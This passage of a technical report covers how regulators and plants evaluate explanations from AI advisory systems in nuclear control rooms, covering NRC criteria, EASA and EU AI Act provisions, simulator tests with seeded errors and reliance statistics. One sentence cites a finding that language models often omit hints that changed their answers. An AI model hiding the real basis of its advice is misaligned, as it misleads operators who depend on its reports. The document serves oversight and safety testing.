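| 9.3-6 | Operators can ask for the basis of the advice in order to follow, interpret and verify it. | The instruments behind the advice, the time and quality of each reading, and independent readings to compare them with |
| 9.3-7 | A lengthy explanation starts with a short version, and operators can ask for more. | Layers of detail, with anything that could reverse the decision on the first |
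| 9.7-1 | Operators can understand the logic of the analysis. | Counterfactuals, confirmed by rerunning the model, that show what would reverse the advice |
| 9.7-2 | If the system can solve a problem in several ways, operators can choose one. | A choice of methods, or a way to enter the operator's own plan for comparison |
| 9.7-3 | Operators can call up the system's rules, knowledge base and solutions. | A summary of the training data and operating limits, similar past cases, and any rules that turn the model's output into advice |
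| 9.7-4 | Operators control how much detail they see. | Layers that the operator can open and close |
| 9.7-5 | The display shows how certain the analysis is and why. | The measured success rate in similar cases, with the number of cases |
| 9.7-6 | The system warns operators when a problem is beyond its capabilities. | Monitoring of the operating limits by ordinary software, with a message naming the limit crossed |
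| 9.7-7 | Operators can see which rules the system used and for which event. | A record of the readings, software version, model output and advice, detailed enough to rerun the case |

For queries under guideline 9.3-6, the NRC wants designers to answer at least the "what" questions, such as what event led to this state and what its consequences are. These questions are about the plant, so ordinary software can often help answer them even if nobody can explain the AI model. According to the guideline's supporting note, operators will not use recommendations whose basis they cannot understand. This claim is less convincing, because people in the drone experiment usually agreed with the software even without an explanation. A reviewer therefore cannot take frequent use of a system as a sign that operators understand it.

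The logic criterion, 9.7-1, is much easier to meet with a causal model than with a learned one, because a reviewer can follow the causal model's calculation from the readings to the recommended action. A tested counterfactual for a learned model shows how the advice would change near one case, but not the logic of the whole analysis. A strict reviewer would record this as a departure from the criterion and then decide whether to accept it.

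Guideline 9.7-5 suggests showing certainty as a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). Medical expert systems of the 1970s used "certainty factors" of this kind. In their original form, a positive factor measured how much the evidence raised a probability, as a share of the largest possible rise:

certainty factor = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

If the readings raise the probability of a leak from 0.10 to 0.40, the factor is 0.30 / 0.90, or about +0.33. An operator could take a positive number to mean a leak is likely, although the line is still more likely to be intact. A measured success rate is easier to interpret, and the number of cases behind it serves as the reason the guideline calls for.

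Guideline 9.7-6 recommends that the system warn the operator when a problem is beyond its capabilities, which is particularly difficult for a learned model. A rule-based program can report that no rule fits the situation, but a typical learned model produces an answer for any set of readings, so the warning usually has to come from separate checks. The guideline also recommends that the system tell the operator, where possible, what further knowledge it needs. For the tank, that could be the reading from transmitter 2.

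A reviewer who applied only these nine guidelines could miss a faulty instrument. Under guideline 9.1-6, which is not one of the nine, the display should show which inputs the automation uses and how good their data are. The example in guideline 9.1-1 is a leaking tank. Automation keeps the level normal by pumping in more water, so operators may not know about the leak until the pump can no longer keep up. A display that showed the inflow as well as the level could reveal the leak, which the level alone would hide.

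### Aviation, European and international provisions

Rules written specifically for AI are newer, less detailed and in some cases still drafts. EASA has published guidance in successive issues of its AI Concept Paper and proposed formal specifications. The EU's AI Act covers many industries. The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US wrote a joint paper on developing AI systems, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published a survey of AI in nuclear applications.

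| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft, with comments due by 12 August 2026 |
| EASA Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposed specifications |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | In force since August 2024 | Law, with obligations phased in |
| Joint paper by the three nuclear regulators | September 2024 | Considerations for developers, not binding |
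| IAEA survey | 2022 | Overview of the field, not a safety standard |

#### Aviation

EASA treats explainability as a separate topic in Issue 2 and defines it as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at a suitable time, about how an AI application produces its results. Timing matters in air traffic control, where a reviewer could reject an explanation that takes 40 seconds to read when the controller has 10, even if it met all nine of the NRC's criteria. EASA also distinguishes what end users need during operations from what developers, authorities and accident investigators need.

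In its 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA says that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context, and that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests asking whether people can realistically perform their expected role in abnormal situations. EASA would also ease the approval of some AI tools used by aviation organisations if people fully and independently verify the output. An advisory system that gives controllers seconds to decide is unlikely to qualify, because they would have too little time to verify its advice.

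EASA's draft Issue 03 (2026) extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which includes rule-based systems. The NRC's older criteria fit rule-based systems well.

EASA's proposed specifications would make AI trustworthiness part of formal regulatory material. EASA wrote them in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 and 14. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that a second proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation rules. In September 2026, EASA still described the specifications as a proposal.

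Reviewers also need to look beyond the provisions on explainability. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* indicate that EASA was moving over-reliance from its ethics objectives to human factors. Reviewers who check only explainability could approve a clear explanation without considering whether it makes controllers too ready to agree with the AI.

#### The EU AI Act

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components used in running critical infrastructure such as electricity supply, so an AI system that advises grid operators falls under them only if it counts as a safety component. The Act mostly covers aviation products indirectly, through aviation rules. The high-risk obligations for critical infrastructure were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them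 until December 2027 at the latest.

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks. They must also describe any technical features for explaining the output, but only "where applicable". The article therefore does not plainly require an explanation with every recommendation.

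Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The NRC, by contrast, mostly checks whether the display has certain features. A tank display could have a query button, a confidence figure and a log, and the operator could still be unable to interpret the advice correctly.

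#### Nuclear regulators

The joint nuclear paper discusses trust throughout a system's life. Adelard quotes a passage in which the three regulators warn that people may either second-guess an AI system or stop checking it because it usually works. They suggest that systems may need alarms for questionable performance and features that indicate uncertainty. These suggestions are close to the NRC's criteria on certainty and on problems beyond the system's capabilities, but they don't include a test a reviewer could use to decide whether a particular display is adequate.

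According to Adelard, the IAEA's publication summarises the state of the art in nuclear AI in 2022, along with the challenges and opportunities. It can help reviewers understand the technology, but they would need criteria from elsewhere for accepting or rejecting an explanation.

### Whether current AI can meet the criteria

The NRC and EASA write as though designers can provide understandable explanations, but Adelard holds that current methods do not produce explanations that are both correct and understandable. Adelard accepts that some models, such as decision trees, are naturally easier to explain, and that systems designed to be explainable from the start may bring significant progress.

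Some of this disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Adelard defines explainability as the ability to provide information that helps an operator eventually trust the output, either by verifying it or by detecting problems. Examples of this information include the data and calculations behind a result. A tank display that shows both transmitters could therefore fit Adelard's definition without explaining why the model estimated a 90% chance of a leak.

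Adelard recommends research to define explainability for nuclear operations. A definition would be useful because, without one, a vendor could promise an "explainable" system and deliver a bar chart when the plant expected independent evidence. It would be better to define explainability by how well the information helps operators tell right advice from wrong than by how well it helps them trust the output, since some of the output will be wrong.

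The disagreement over the model's reasoning remains, and which side the evidence supports depends on the technology. Young's finding that language models often do not mention hints that changed their answers supports Adelard's doubts. GridOptions supports the more optimistic view because operators can inspect the calculations behind its plans. A regulator therefore has good reason to demand a full account of the logic from a rule-based adviser, but should not assume that a learned model can supply one.

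#### What each position means for approval

If explanations work as the guidelines intend, a plant can argue that its operators will catch many of the system's errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If operators refuse 80% of those, they will accept 10, but if the explanation helps less than expected and they refuse only 30%, they will accept 35. A plant that assumed the 80% rate because its display had passed a checklist would then have 3.5 times as many accepted errors as it expected.

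On Adelard's view, the plant has to justify the whole arrangement of AI, people, instruments and other safeguards. Adelard describes three arguments a plant could use, separately or together:

- The system's failures are harmless. For the tank, a backup supply could keep the equipment cool if the operator wrongly isolates the line.
- Something else prevents the harm. Ordinary software could block the advice to isolate whenever the transmitters disagree.
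- The benefits outweigh the risks. The plant could show that the system prevents more damage from leaks than it causes through lost cooling.

None of these arguments depends on explanations from the AI model. Under Adelard's position, a regulator could therefore approve an advisory system with weak explanations, as long as the other safeguards are strong enough.

In its route map, Adelard rates advice as low risk compared with systems that act on their own, but warns that the risk could still be high if the advice misled operators during critical operations. It also treats hard-to-detect failures, including plausible but wrong outputs, as more serious than obvious ones, so a persuasive explanation could raise the risk.

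Adelard also notes that many organisations have published principles such as transparency and human oversight with little guidance on applying them. It proposes turning each principle into specific claims and identifying the evidence for each. For the tank, this could produce three claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The display names every instrument whose failure would reverse the advice. | Recorded cases, rerun with each reading removed or altered |
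| The display reveals a disagreement between the transmitters. | Screens from simulated transmitter faults |
| Operators refuse wrong advice more often with the explanation. | Tests with seeded errors |

To resolve the dispute in practice, a regulator could accept the first two claims after an adequacy review but refuse to count operators as a safeguard until the plant has evidence for the third. The plant would also have to repeat the relevant checks after a model update.

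### Checklists and satisfaction scales

Reviewers who want a ready-made questionnaire often use one of the two in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). One is the explanation goodness checklist, in which researchers or independent judges answer yes-or-no questions about whether an explanation helps people understand how the system works, has enough detail, is complete enough, shows how to use the system, and indicates how accurate and trustworthy the system is.

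The explanation satisfaction scale covers similar points but is for people who have used the system. They rate how strongly they agree or disagree, on a five-point scale, with statements about whether the explanation seems complete, is useful for their goals, and helps them judge when to trust the system.

Both questionnaires are quick and can reveal problems. If most operators say that an explanation does not show them how to use the advice, the designers should find out why. Reviewers should look at each answer separately, because the average score can hide such a problem. An operator who gives seven statements a 5 and the statement about when to trust the system a 1 still has an average of 4.5.

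High satisfaction does not show that operators make better decisions. Operators can rate only what they see, so an explanation that omits transmitter 2's steady reading may seem complete to someone who does not know about it. They may also rate fluent text highly even when it weakens their judgement, as the drone experiment suggested. Hoffman and colleagues treat satisfaction as separate from users' understanding, their trust and their performance with the system, and recommend measuring all of these.

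The checklist has a similar weakness because its questions are general. Two careful judges can disagree about whether an explanation is "complete". A plant can replace that question with more useful, specific ones, such as "Does the first screen show both level readings?"

### A worked review of the tank explanation

In this invented review, the advisory system displays the following text:

> Isolate the line. The tank level is falling steadily and the flow into the cooling line is above normal, which is consistent with a leak. Isolating the line now will protect the pump. Confidence: 90%.

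A "More" button opens a bar chart showing a share of 0.60 for the level and 0.20 for the flow. The model receives readings only from transmitter 1 and the flow meter. Its developers trained it on data from leaks and normal operation. A fixed rule recommends isolation when the estimated leak probability is 0.40 or higher.

The reviewers have two cases with identical model inputs. In one, both transmitters show a falling level and the line is leaking. In the other, transmitter 2 is steady, transmitter 1 has drifted, and the flow is high only because the equipment needs more water. They add guideline 9.1-6 to the nine because the advice depends heavily on one instrument.

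| Guideline | What the reviewers find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9.3-6, queries | The chart shows two inputs but does not name the transmitter, offer a way to verify its reading or mention the loss of cooling. | Partly met |
| 9.3-7, short version first | The text takes a few seconds to read, and the chart is one click away. | Met |
| 9.7-1, logic | The operator cannot see that losing the level reading would reverse the advice. | Not met |
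| 9.7-2, choice of strategy | The system has only one method. | Not applicable |
| 9.7-3, rules and knowledge | The operator cannot see the 0.40 rule, the operating limits or the kinds of cases used in training. | Not met |
| 9.7-4, control of detail | The operator can open and close the chart. | Met |
| 9.7-5, certainty | The screen gives no reason for the 90%, and only 150 of 200 past recommendations with that figure were right. | Not met |
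| 9.7-6, limits | The training data contained no faulty transmitters, but no warning appears when the two disagree. | Not met |
| 9.7-7, record | A log stores the readings, software version and output, but only engineers can open it. | Partly met |
| 9.1-6, inputs and their quality | The screen does not show whether the level reading is reliable. | Not met |

The departures differ in importance, so counting the results would give a poor verdict. Operators can manage for 20 minutes without access to the log. The problem with the confidence figure is more serious, and the developers should replace the figure with the measured 75% and the number of cases. But even a perfectly calibrated figure would be the same in both cases, as would the text and the chart.

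The reviewers therefore record this finding:

> The explanation is inadequate because it is the same whether the line is leaking or transmitter 1 has failed. It omits the reading from transmitter 2, which would show the operator that the advice may be wrong.

They require the developers to show both level readings next to every recommendation to isolate the line. If the readings differ by more than 4 centimetres, ordinary software must withhold the recommendation and display this instead:

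> Level falling on transmitter 1, steady on transmitter 2. Compare the flows at both ends of the line.

The reviewers choose 4 centimetres because the two transmitters normally differ by up to 3. A transmitter that drifts by 2 centimetres a minute will usually cross the limit within about two minutes, and until then the operator can compare the two readings directly. The developers must then rerun both cases, along with recorded faults in which a transmitter drifts more slowly, and add a case in which a shared cable fault makes both transmitters show the same false fall. The new display would not reveal that cable fault, so the operator would still need the flow comparison before isolating the line.

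## Testing with operators before a system is given a larger role

The reviewers in the tank example required the developers to show both level readings next to the advice. Only a test with operators can show whether they will look at the second reading and refuse to isolate the line when that reading is steady. Testing should start outside a working plant, where mistakes do no harm, and the system should be given more influence only as the results justify it.

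### What existing frameworks cover

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already has a method for testing control rooms with crews. Its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, Revision 3, November 2012) guides staff who review how a plant designs and tests its control room. One of the later steps is integrated system validation, in which crews handle realistic events in a simulator with the final equipment, software and procedures. People who had no part in the design run the test. The model is still in use, and Revision 4 of NUREG-0700, the NRC's guidelines for screens and controls, refers to it (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026). A plant that used the 2020 revision of those guidelines for its adequacy review should check its findings against Revision 4.

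Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, note that NUREG-0711 treats evaluation almost entirely as this final validation. An older framework, GONUKE (Guideline for Operational Nuclear Usability and Knowledge Elicitation), adds 11 other kinds by applying three types of evaluation in each of four development phases, from planning to operation. Experts can compare a design with a standard, users can try it out, or developers can collect knowledge from the people who run the present system. To evaluate an explanation, developers could ask operators to think aloud as they look at an early version of the display, long before a full simulator test.

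GAINE adapts the grid to language models. In each of its four phases (data, development, deployment and monitoring), developers check whether the model is built correctly, whether it works as intended and how it compares with other models or earlier versions. Every check has an automated form and a human one. Boring and colleagues, who have worked with a small language model that searches NRC documents, report that people can have trouble using or trusting a model that does well on automated measures. A plant can use GAINE to find which kind of test it has missed, but GAINE doesn't include specific measures, so the plant has to work out how to measure whether operators refuse wrong advice.

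In its route map, Adelard proposes that the nuclear industry deploy simple, less critical AI systems first and apply the lessons to harder ones. It describes four cases: systems with minimal safety risk, systems whose risk other equipment can limit, systems whose risk is hard to limit but tolerable, and safety-critical systems under tight constraints. These cases rank different systems by risk and are not stages for testing a single system. Adelard expects AI in control rooms to become justifiable only in the last phase of its research plan, which it puts at three to ten years. In March 2026, it judged the industry to be still early in the first phase.

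### Five stages

The sequence below combines ideas from different sources, none of which sets out the whole sequence. The last column shows the source closest to each stage. The conditions for moving to the next stage are suggestions.

| Stage | What it can reveal about explanations | Condition for moving on | Closest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | Whether they are accurate and include facts that could reverse the advice | They differ between a real leak and a faulty transmitter | Boring and colleagues, data and development phases |
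| Simulator | Whether crews refuse wrong advice more or less often with them | Crews reach a refusal rate that the plant set beforehand | NRC, integrated system validation |
| Shadow operation | How often they cite bad readings in real conditions | The system's error rate and stated confidence hold up on live data | NRC, new displays that do not yet work |
| Limited advisory use | Whether operators still check the advice in daily work | Checking and refusal do not decline over several months | NRC, monitoring of initial operation |
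| Wider authority | Whether they still help with new kinds of advice or less time to object | Each further step passes its own tests | Adelard, phased deployment |

Testing on recorded cases takes the least effort because developers can rerun hundreds of them automatically. They can also alter one reading in a recorded case to imitate a drifting transmitter, then use the system's resulting recommendation as realistic wrong advice in the simulator. But operators who study recorded cases at a desk have no deadline and no other alarms, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would do on shift.

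### Designing the simulator test

The central question is whether crews make better decisions when the same advice comes with an explanation. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes a medical experiment that made this comparison with clinicians in 13 US states. Accurate AI advice raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers could measure how little the explanations helped only because one group saw the biased advice without them.

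The tank test needs three versions of the display: the advice alone, the advice with both transmitter readings, and the advice with both readings and written reasons. If only the version with written reasons showed transmitter 2, any improvement could come from the reading instead of the reasons. In every version, crews should be able to find transmitter 2 on another screen, as they could in the plant. They should also handle some faults without AI advice, so that the plant can compare the results with its existing control room.

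#### Seeded errors

A seeded error should be a mistake that the system could really make. For example, testers can feed the system readings from a drifting transmitter and let it generate its own advice and explanation. If they write the explanation by hand, they may make it more or less persuasive than one the system would produce.

The NRC wants some scenarios to provoke human errors so that testers can see whether crews recover. It also asks for heavy workloads, sudden changes in workload and, where possible, fatigue. It warns against relying too much on "textbook" accidents or on events that testers expect to end well.

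One of the NRC's examples would suit a test of AI advice. A steam generator tube has ruptured, but the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it have failed. The remaining signs are slight changes in pressure and level, which could have other causes. An advisory system given the same readings might recommend the procedure for a different fault, and its explanation could fit the readings from every instrument that still worked.

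Before the test, someone should confirm that a crew can find the faulty transmitter within the time limit by comparing the flows. If the crew doesn't have a fair chance to find the error, the result will depend more on the plant's instruments than on the explanation.

Seeded errors should also be rare, because crews that see them often will check more than they would in service. Stein argues that when an aid is right 95% of the time, its most serious failures may come after people have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. The first seeded error should therefore follow a long run of correct advice. Testers can tell crews that the system may be wrong without saying how often. Crews' responses to correct recommendations also count in the results, because they show whether crews reject good advice.

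#### Crews and time limits

The NRC wants participants to represent the people who will do the work, so they should be licensed operators instead of trainers or engineers. It excludes anyone who belongs to the design organisation or took part in earlier evaluations, and it warns against picking the best crews. Participants should train until their performance is stable, but not on the test scenarios.

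These conditions are much stricter than those in most research on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found that 20 used novices.

Testing complete crews is important because a second person does not guarantee a second check. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag. In the tank test, the supervisor might ask about transmitter 2 or assume the operator had already checked it.

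The NRC prefers to balance scenarios deliberately when there are few crews, because random assignment controls bias only when there are many crews. To compare two of the display versions, half the crews could face a drifting transmitter with the written reasons and a blocked inlet without them, while the other half did the reverse. No crew would see the same fault twice, and the order would vary.

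The simulator should enforce the actual time constraints, such as the 20-minute limit in the tank scenario and the 12 minutes a colleague needs to read the gauge. The NRC recommends that information arrive with the same delays as in the plant, and that the simulation include the extra time needed to put on protective clothing for work in hazardous areas. It also recommends scripted answers for the people a crew might telephone. The scripts make a tester who knows about the fault less likely to give it away.

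#### What to measure

The NRC separates pass/fail measures, which determine whether a design is acceptable, from diagnostic measures, which help explain the results. The choices below apply that distinction to the tank.

| Measure | In the tank test | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the crew isolates the line | Pass/fail |
| Time | Minutes from the advice to the first independent check and to the decision | Pass/fail for the deadline, diagnostic for the rest |
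| Workload | Ratings after each scenario and the number of other alarms missed | Diagnostic |
| Awareness of the plant | Answers about the true tank level and the state of the cooling | Diagnostic |

The plant should set a criterion for each measure before the test. The NRC accepts several bases for a criterion, including an engineering requirement, the performance of an existing system and expert judgement. If the plant's safety case assumes that crews refuse 80% of wrong recommendations, 80% is the requirement. The questions about awareness must be the same for every version of the display. In the simulated chemical plant, the questions differed between versions.

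Asking people what they would do is a poor substitute for these measures. Stein describes pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but who did so in the simulator.

### The two reliance ratios

A count of correct decisions does not show what the advice changed. An operator who already believed that a line was leaking would have isolated it without the advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore ask people to decide, see the advice and decide again. They keep only the cases where either the first answer or the advice is right, but not both.

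| First answer | Advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The operator switched to right advice | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | The operator kept a right answer | Over-reliance |

They calculate one ratio from each row. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates the formulas, which in words are:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

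relative self-reliance = right answers kept / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who ignores all advice scores the reverse. An explanation that helps people tell right advice from wrong should raise at least one ratio without lowering the other.

Suppose a simulator test of the tank's advisory system gives these invented results:

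| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 30 of 40 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Correct decisions | 42 of 60 (70%) | 44 of 60 (73%) |

With the explanation, operators make two more correct decisions, but their resistance to wrong advice falls from 60% to 40%. The explanation mainly makes them more willing to accept advice. The drone experiment had the same pattern, with higher accuracy and lower relative self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* also found a trade-off. Explanations with similar examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature attributions, but relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than with no explanation.

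The ratios leave out one of the most dangerous situations in a control room, when the operator and the system make the same mistake. If both take a drifting transmitter for a leak, the operator's first answer matches the system's advice, and Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case. They regard a later correction as collaboration rather than reliance. Testers should report these cases separately, because it matters a great deal for a plant whether the explanation leads the operator to transmitter 2.

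Asking operators for their own answer before showing them the advice can also change the result, because judging first is a way to reduce over-reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step method and only four showed the advice from the start. If operators will see the advice immediately in service, some trials should show it immediately as well. Those trials cannot produce the two ratios, but they can measure how often crews accept wrong advice under the conditions they will face.

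### Whether the system should advance

The answer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the table below, missing correct advice counts as one unit of harm. The last three columns show the total harm if abandoning a correct answer because of wrong advice counts as one, two or five units. The first row assumes that operators without AI would have kept their first answers.

| Option | Right advice missed | Right answers given up | Total at 1 unit | Total at 2 units | Total at 5 units |
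|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Advice without explanation | 10 | 8 | 18 | 26 | 50 |
| Advice with explanation | 4 | 12 | 16 | 28 | 64 |

The explanation is worth including only if an operator who gives up a correct answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as one who fails to take correct advice. If the harm is between 1.5 and 3.75 times as great, operators do best with the advice alone. Above 3.75 times, they do better without the system.

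These limits apply only to the mix of cases in the test. Testers seeded many errors, so wrong advice accounts for 20 of the 60 disagreements. If service produced only four cases of wrong advice for every 40 in which right advice could correct an operator, both limits would rise fivefold, to 7.5 and about 19. Shadow operation can supply the real frequencies, because it records what operators decide unaided alongside what the system would have recommended. But if operators grow less careful when errors are rare, their resistance to wrong advice could fall below the 40% in the test, which would lower the limits again.

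The numbers are also uncertain. If the explanation made no difference, chance would still produce a gap in relative AI reliance at least as large as the observed one about one time in seven, and a gap in relative self-reliance at least as large as the observed one about one time in three. Both the improvement and the fall in resistance are therefore unproven. A plant that wants to count operators as a safeguard has to show that they work as one, so it isn't enough for a vendor to argue that the fall is unproven.

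On these results, the system should not yet advise operators to isolate the cooling line in the real plant. With either display, operators gave up at least 40% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. For an action that could do serious damage, a plant should require a minimum relative self-reliance, perhaps 90%, whatever the overall score. The NRC likewise expects plants to resolve any problem found by a pass/fail measure before they accept a design.

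The system can still go into shadow operation, where nobody acts on its output. Meanwhile, the developers can display the reading from transmitter 2 next to the advice and repeat the simulator test. Advice on a minor, reversible action, such as which of two identical pumps to run, could move to the next stage sooner.

### What small tests can prove

Suppose the revised display does much better and no crew accepts a seeded error. The true acceptance rate could still be well above zero. If crews accept wrong advice with probability p, the chance that they accept none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

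upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent trials with no wrong advice accepted | 95% upper bound on the acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If crews accept no wrong recommendations in 30 trials, their true acceptance rate could still be nearly one in ten. To show that the rate is below 5%, testers need 59 trials without a single acceptance, or 93 trials in total if one wrong recommendation is accepted. The plant has to fix the number of trials in advance, because these figures no longer hold if testers add trials until the result looks good enough.

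The bound also applies only to the kinds of error in the test. If operators refused bad advice caused by a drifting transmitter 59 times, that would be little evidence that they would refuse bad advice caused by a blocked inlet.

#### Why repeated trials with one crew count for less

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but trials with the same crew are not. Suppose four crews in five always check transmitter 2 and the fifth never does, so that crews accept 20% of the wrong advice overall. If one randomly chosen crew completes all 30 trials, there is an 80% chance that it accepts no wrong advice, and the formula would then give an acceptance rate below 9.5%. With 30 different crews, the chance of that result would be about one in 800.

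A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per crew and ρ measures how alike a crew's results are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Six crews with ten trials each make 60 trials. If ρ is 0.5, these count as only about 11 independent trials, and a perfect result gives an upper bound of about 24% instead of just under 5%. The correction is an approximation. When every result is the same, testers have to take ρ from other studies or assume a cautious value, because the test cannot show how much crews differ.

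Once operators have caught a seeded error, they expect more, so they may reject later recommendations because they suspect a test rather than because of the explanation. A plant with six crews therefore gets about six fresh trials of any one error. Plants could combine their results if they use the same system and have similar procedures and crew training.

#### Comparing two displays

It takes even more trials to show that one display is better than another. Testers need about 97 cases per display in which the operator was right at first and the advice was wrong to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in relative self-reliance from 60% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level. Even online experiments with hundreds of people can be inconclusive. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants refused 40.0% of wrong verdicts when given no explanation and 37.7% when given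 one. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations ranged from a 31% fall in the odds of refusal to a 20% rise.

It is easier to show that a display is bad with a small test than to show that it is good. If three of six crews accept the same wrong advice, the true acceptance rate is at least 15%, with 95% confidence, which is enough reason to stop and change the display. Recordings of those three crews may also show what went wrong, such as nobody opening the screen with transmitter 2.

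The NRC asks plants to document the limits of their tests and the statistical and logical basis for their conclusions. One limit it mentions is that a simulator may lack the conflict between production and safety. A crew can stop to check in a simulator without losing anything, but may be under pressure to keep production going in a plant.

### From the simulator to live use

During shadow operation, the system runs on live data and the crew on duty does not see its output. The closest case in NUREG-0711 is a new display installed beside the old equipment before the display works. The NRC notes that this helps operators get used to the display, but that it adds clutter and operators may use the display by mistake. It wants the plant to mark the display clearly as not working. A visible AI recommendation would carry a greater risk, because operators could act on it even if it were labeled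 as not for use. The output should therefore go to a separate room or a log during shadow operation.

Shadow operation shows how the system performs with real noise, maintenance and unusual operating modes. Engineers can check how often an explanation cited a bad reading or omitted an important one. They can also review cases where the system and the crew disagreed to find out which was right. But because nobody on duty sees the explanations, this stage cannot show how they affect decisions. A long period without serious faults may also leave the explanations untested.

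Limited advisory use is the first time operators see the system's advice in real work. The plant can limit the advice to a few kinds of recommendation, to normal operation or to shifts with an extra supervisor. After any change to a control room, the NRC wants the plant to have a plan for monitoring initial operation, so that staff can find problems with the new displays, habits that no longer suit the changed control room and unexpected effects on teamwork. For an advisory system, the plant should also record how long operators take to accept advice and how often they open the independent readings before accepting it.

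Testers should not deliberately introduce wrong advice in a live plant, because a crew that accepted it could do real damage. Once the system is in use, they can keep testing in the simulator whether operators reject wrong advice, using the same display and software version as the plant. They can compare those results with the few real errors that occur.

A larger role can mean giving more kinds of advice or moving to limited control, where the system acts first and operators can intervene. Adelard recommends developing and trialling assurance methods for systems up to limited control before attempting full autonomy. Success with advice is weak evidence for limited control, because the operator's task is different. With 20 minutes before the pump runs dry, an operator can read the system's reasons and compare the flows before isolating the line. If the system closes the valve itself, the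 operator has to notice, understand and reverse the action before the equipment overheats. To test this, the plant would need new scenarios in which the system takes wrong actions instead of giving wrong advice.

### What should reopen the decision

A decision to give a system a larger role applies to a particular model, plant and group of operators, and all three change. The following triggers and responses are a synthesis.

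| Trigger | What may have changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The advice, its errors or the wording of explanations | All recorded cases, then the simulator test if an important case changes |
| Changed plant conditions | The instruments, procedures or operating limits | Cases that involve the change, and shadow operation for new conditions |
| Habituation | How often operators check the advice | Simulator sessions with rare seeded errors |
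| Loss of skill | How well operators diagnose faults unaided | Simulator sessions without the advisory system |

Boring and colleagues suggest that a slight refinement of an established language model may need only a limited set of evaluations, but Adelard warns that retraining can change a model's behaviour on all inputs. To address both points, developers can automatically rerun every recorded case, including the seeded errors, after each update. Crews then need to repeat the simulator test only if any advice or explanation changes in an important way. A new language model that only rewrites the explanations also counts as an update, because more fluent wording could make operators accept more wrong advice.

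Plant changes are easier to overlook because the software stays the same. A new pump could alter the normal flow, or a modified cable route could make both transmitters depend on one power supply. The plant's procedure for approving modifications should therefore include a check of whether the change affects any reading or assumption that the AI's advice depends on.

#### Habituation and loss of skill

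Habituation means paying less attention to something familiar. Stein expects it to develop over months or years as AI output keeps proving reliable, until people treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. The paper is about reviewers who use AI to examine safety evidence, often with months for each review, not control room operators. Stein says direct evidence is limited even for those reviewers, and draws on research from aviation, medicine and defence. The same gradual change is plausible in operators, but a plant has to measure it in its own crews.

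Loss of skill can go unnoticed for longer. Stein warns that an organisation may keep up its pace of work while losing the ability to find errors on its own. In the tank example, operators who rarely compare the flows themselves may forget that a difference of 1 cubic metre an hour is normal. Before the system goes into use, the plant should record how quickly and accurately crews diagnose faults without it. The plant can then detect a decline by testing crews without AI again later.

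The NRC wants plants to track trends in human performance, for example during regular simulator training, and detect a decline before it compromises safety. It does not expect them to repeat the full validation periodically. Stein reports that aviation training works better when it exposes people to deliberate automation failures than when it only warns them. Seeded errors in training can therefore both test and improve operators' resistance to wrong advice. But crews may come to expect these errors in the simulator and remain trusting in the control room. Records of how often crews check advice during real shifts would help reveal that difference.

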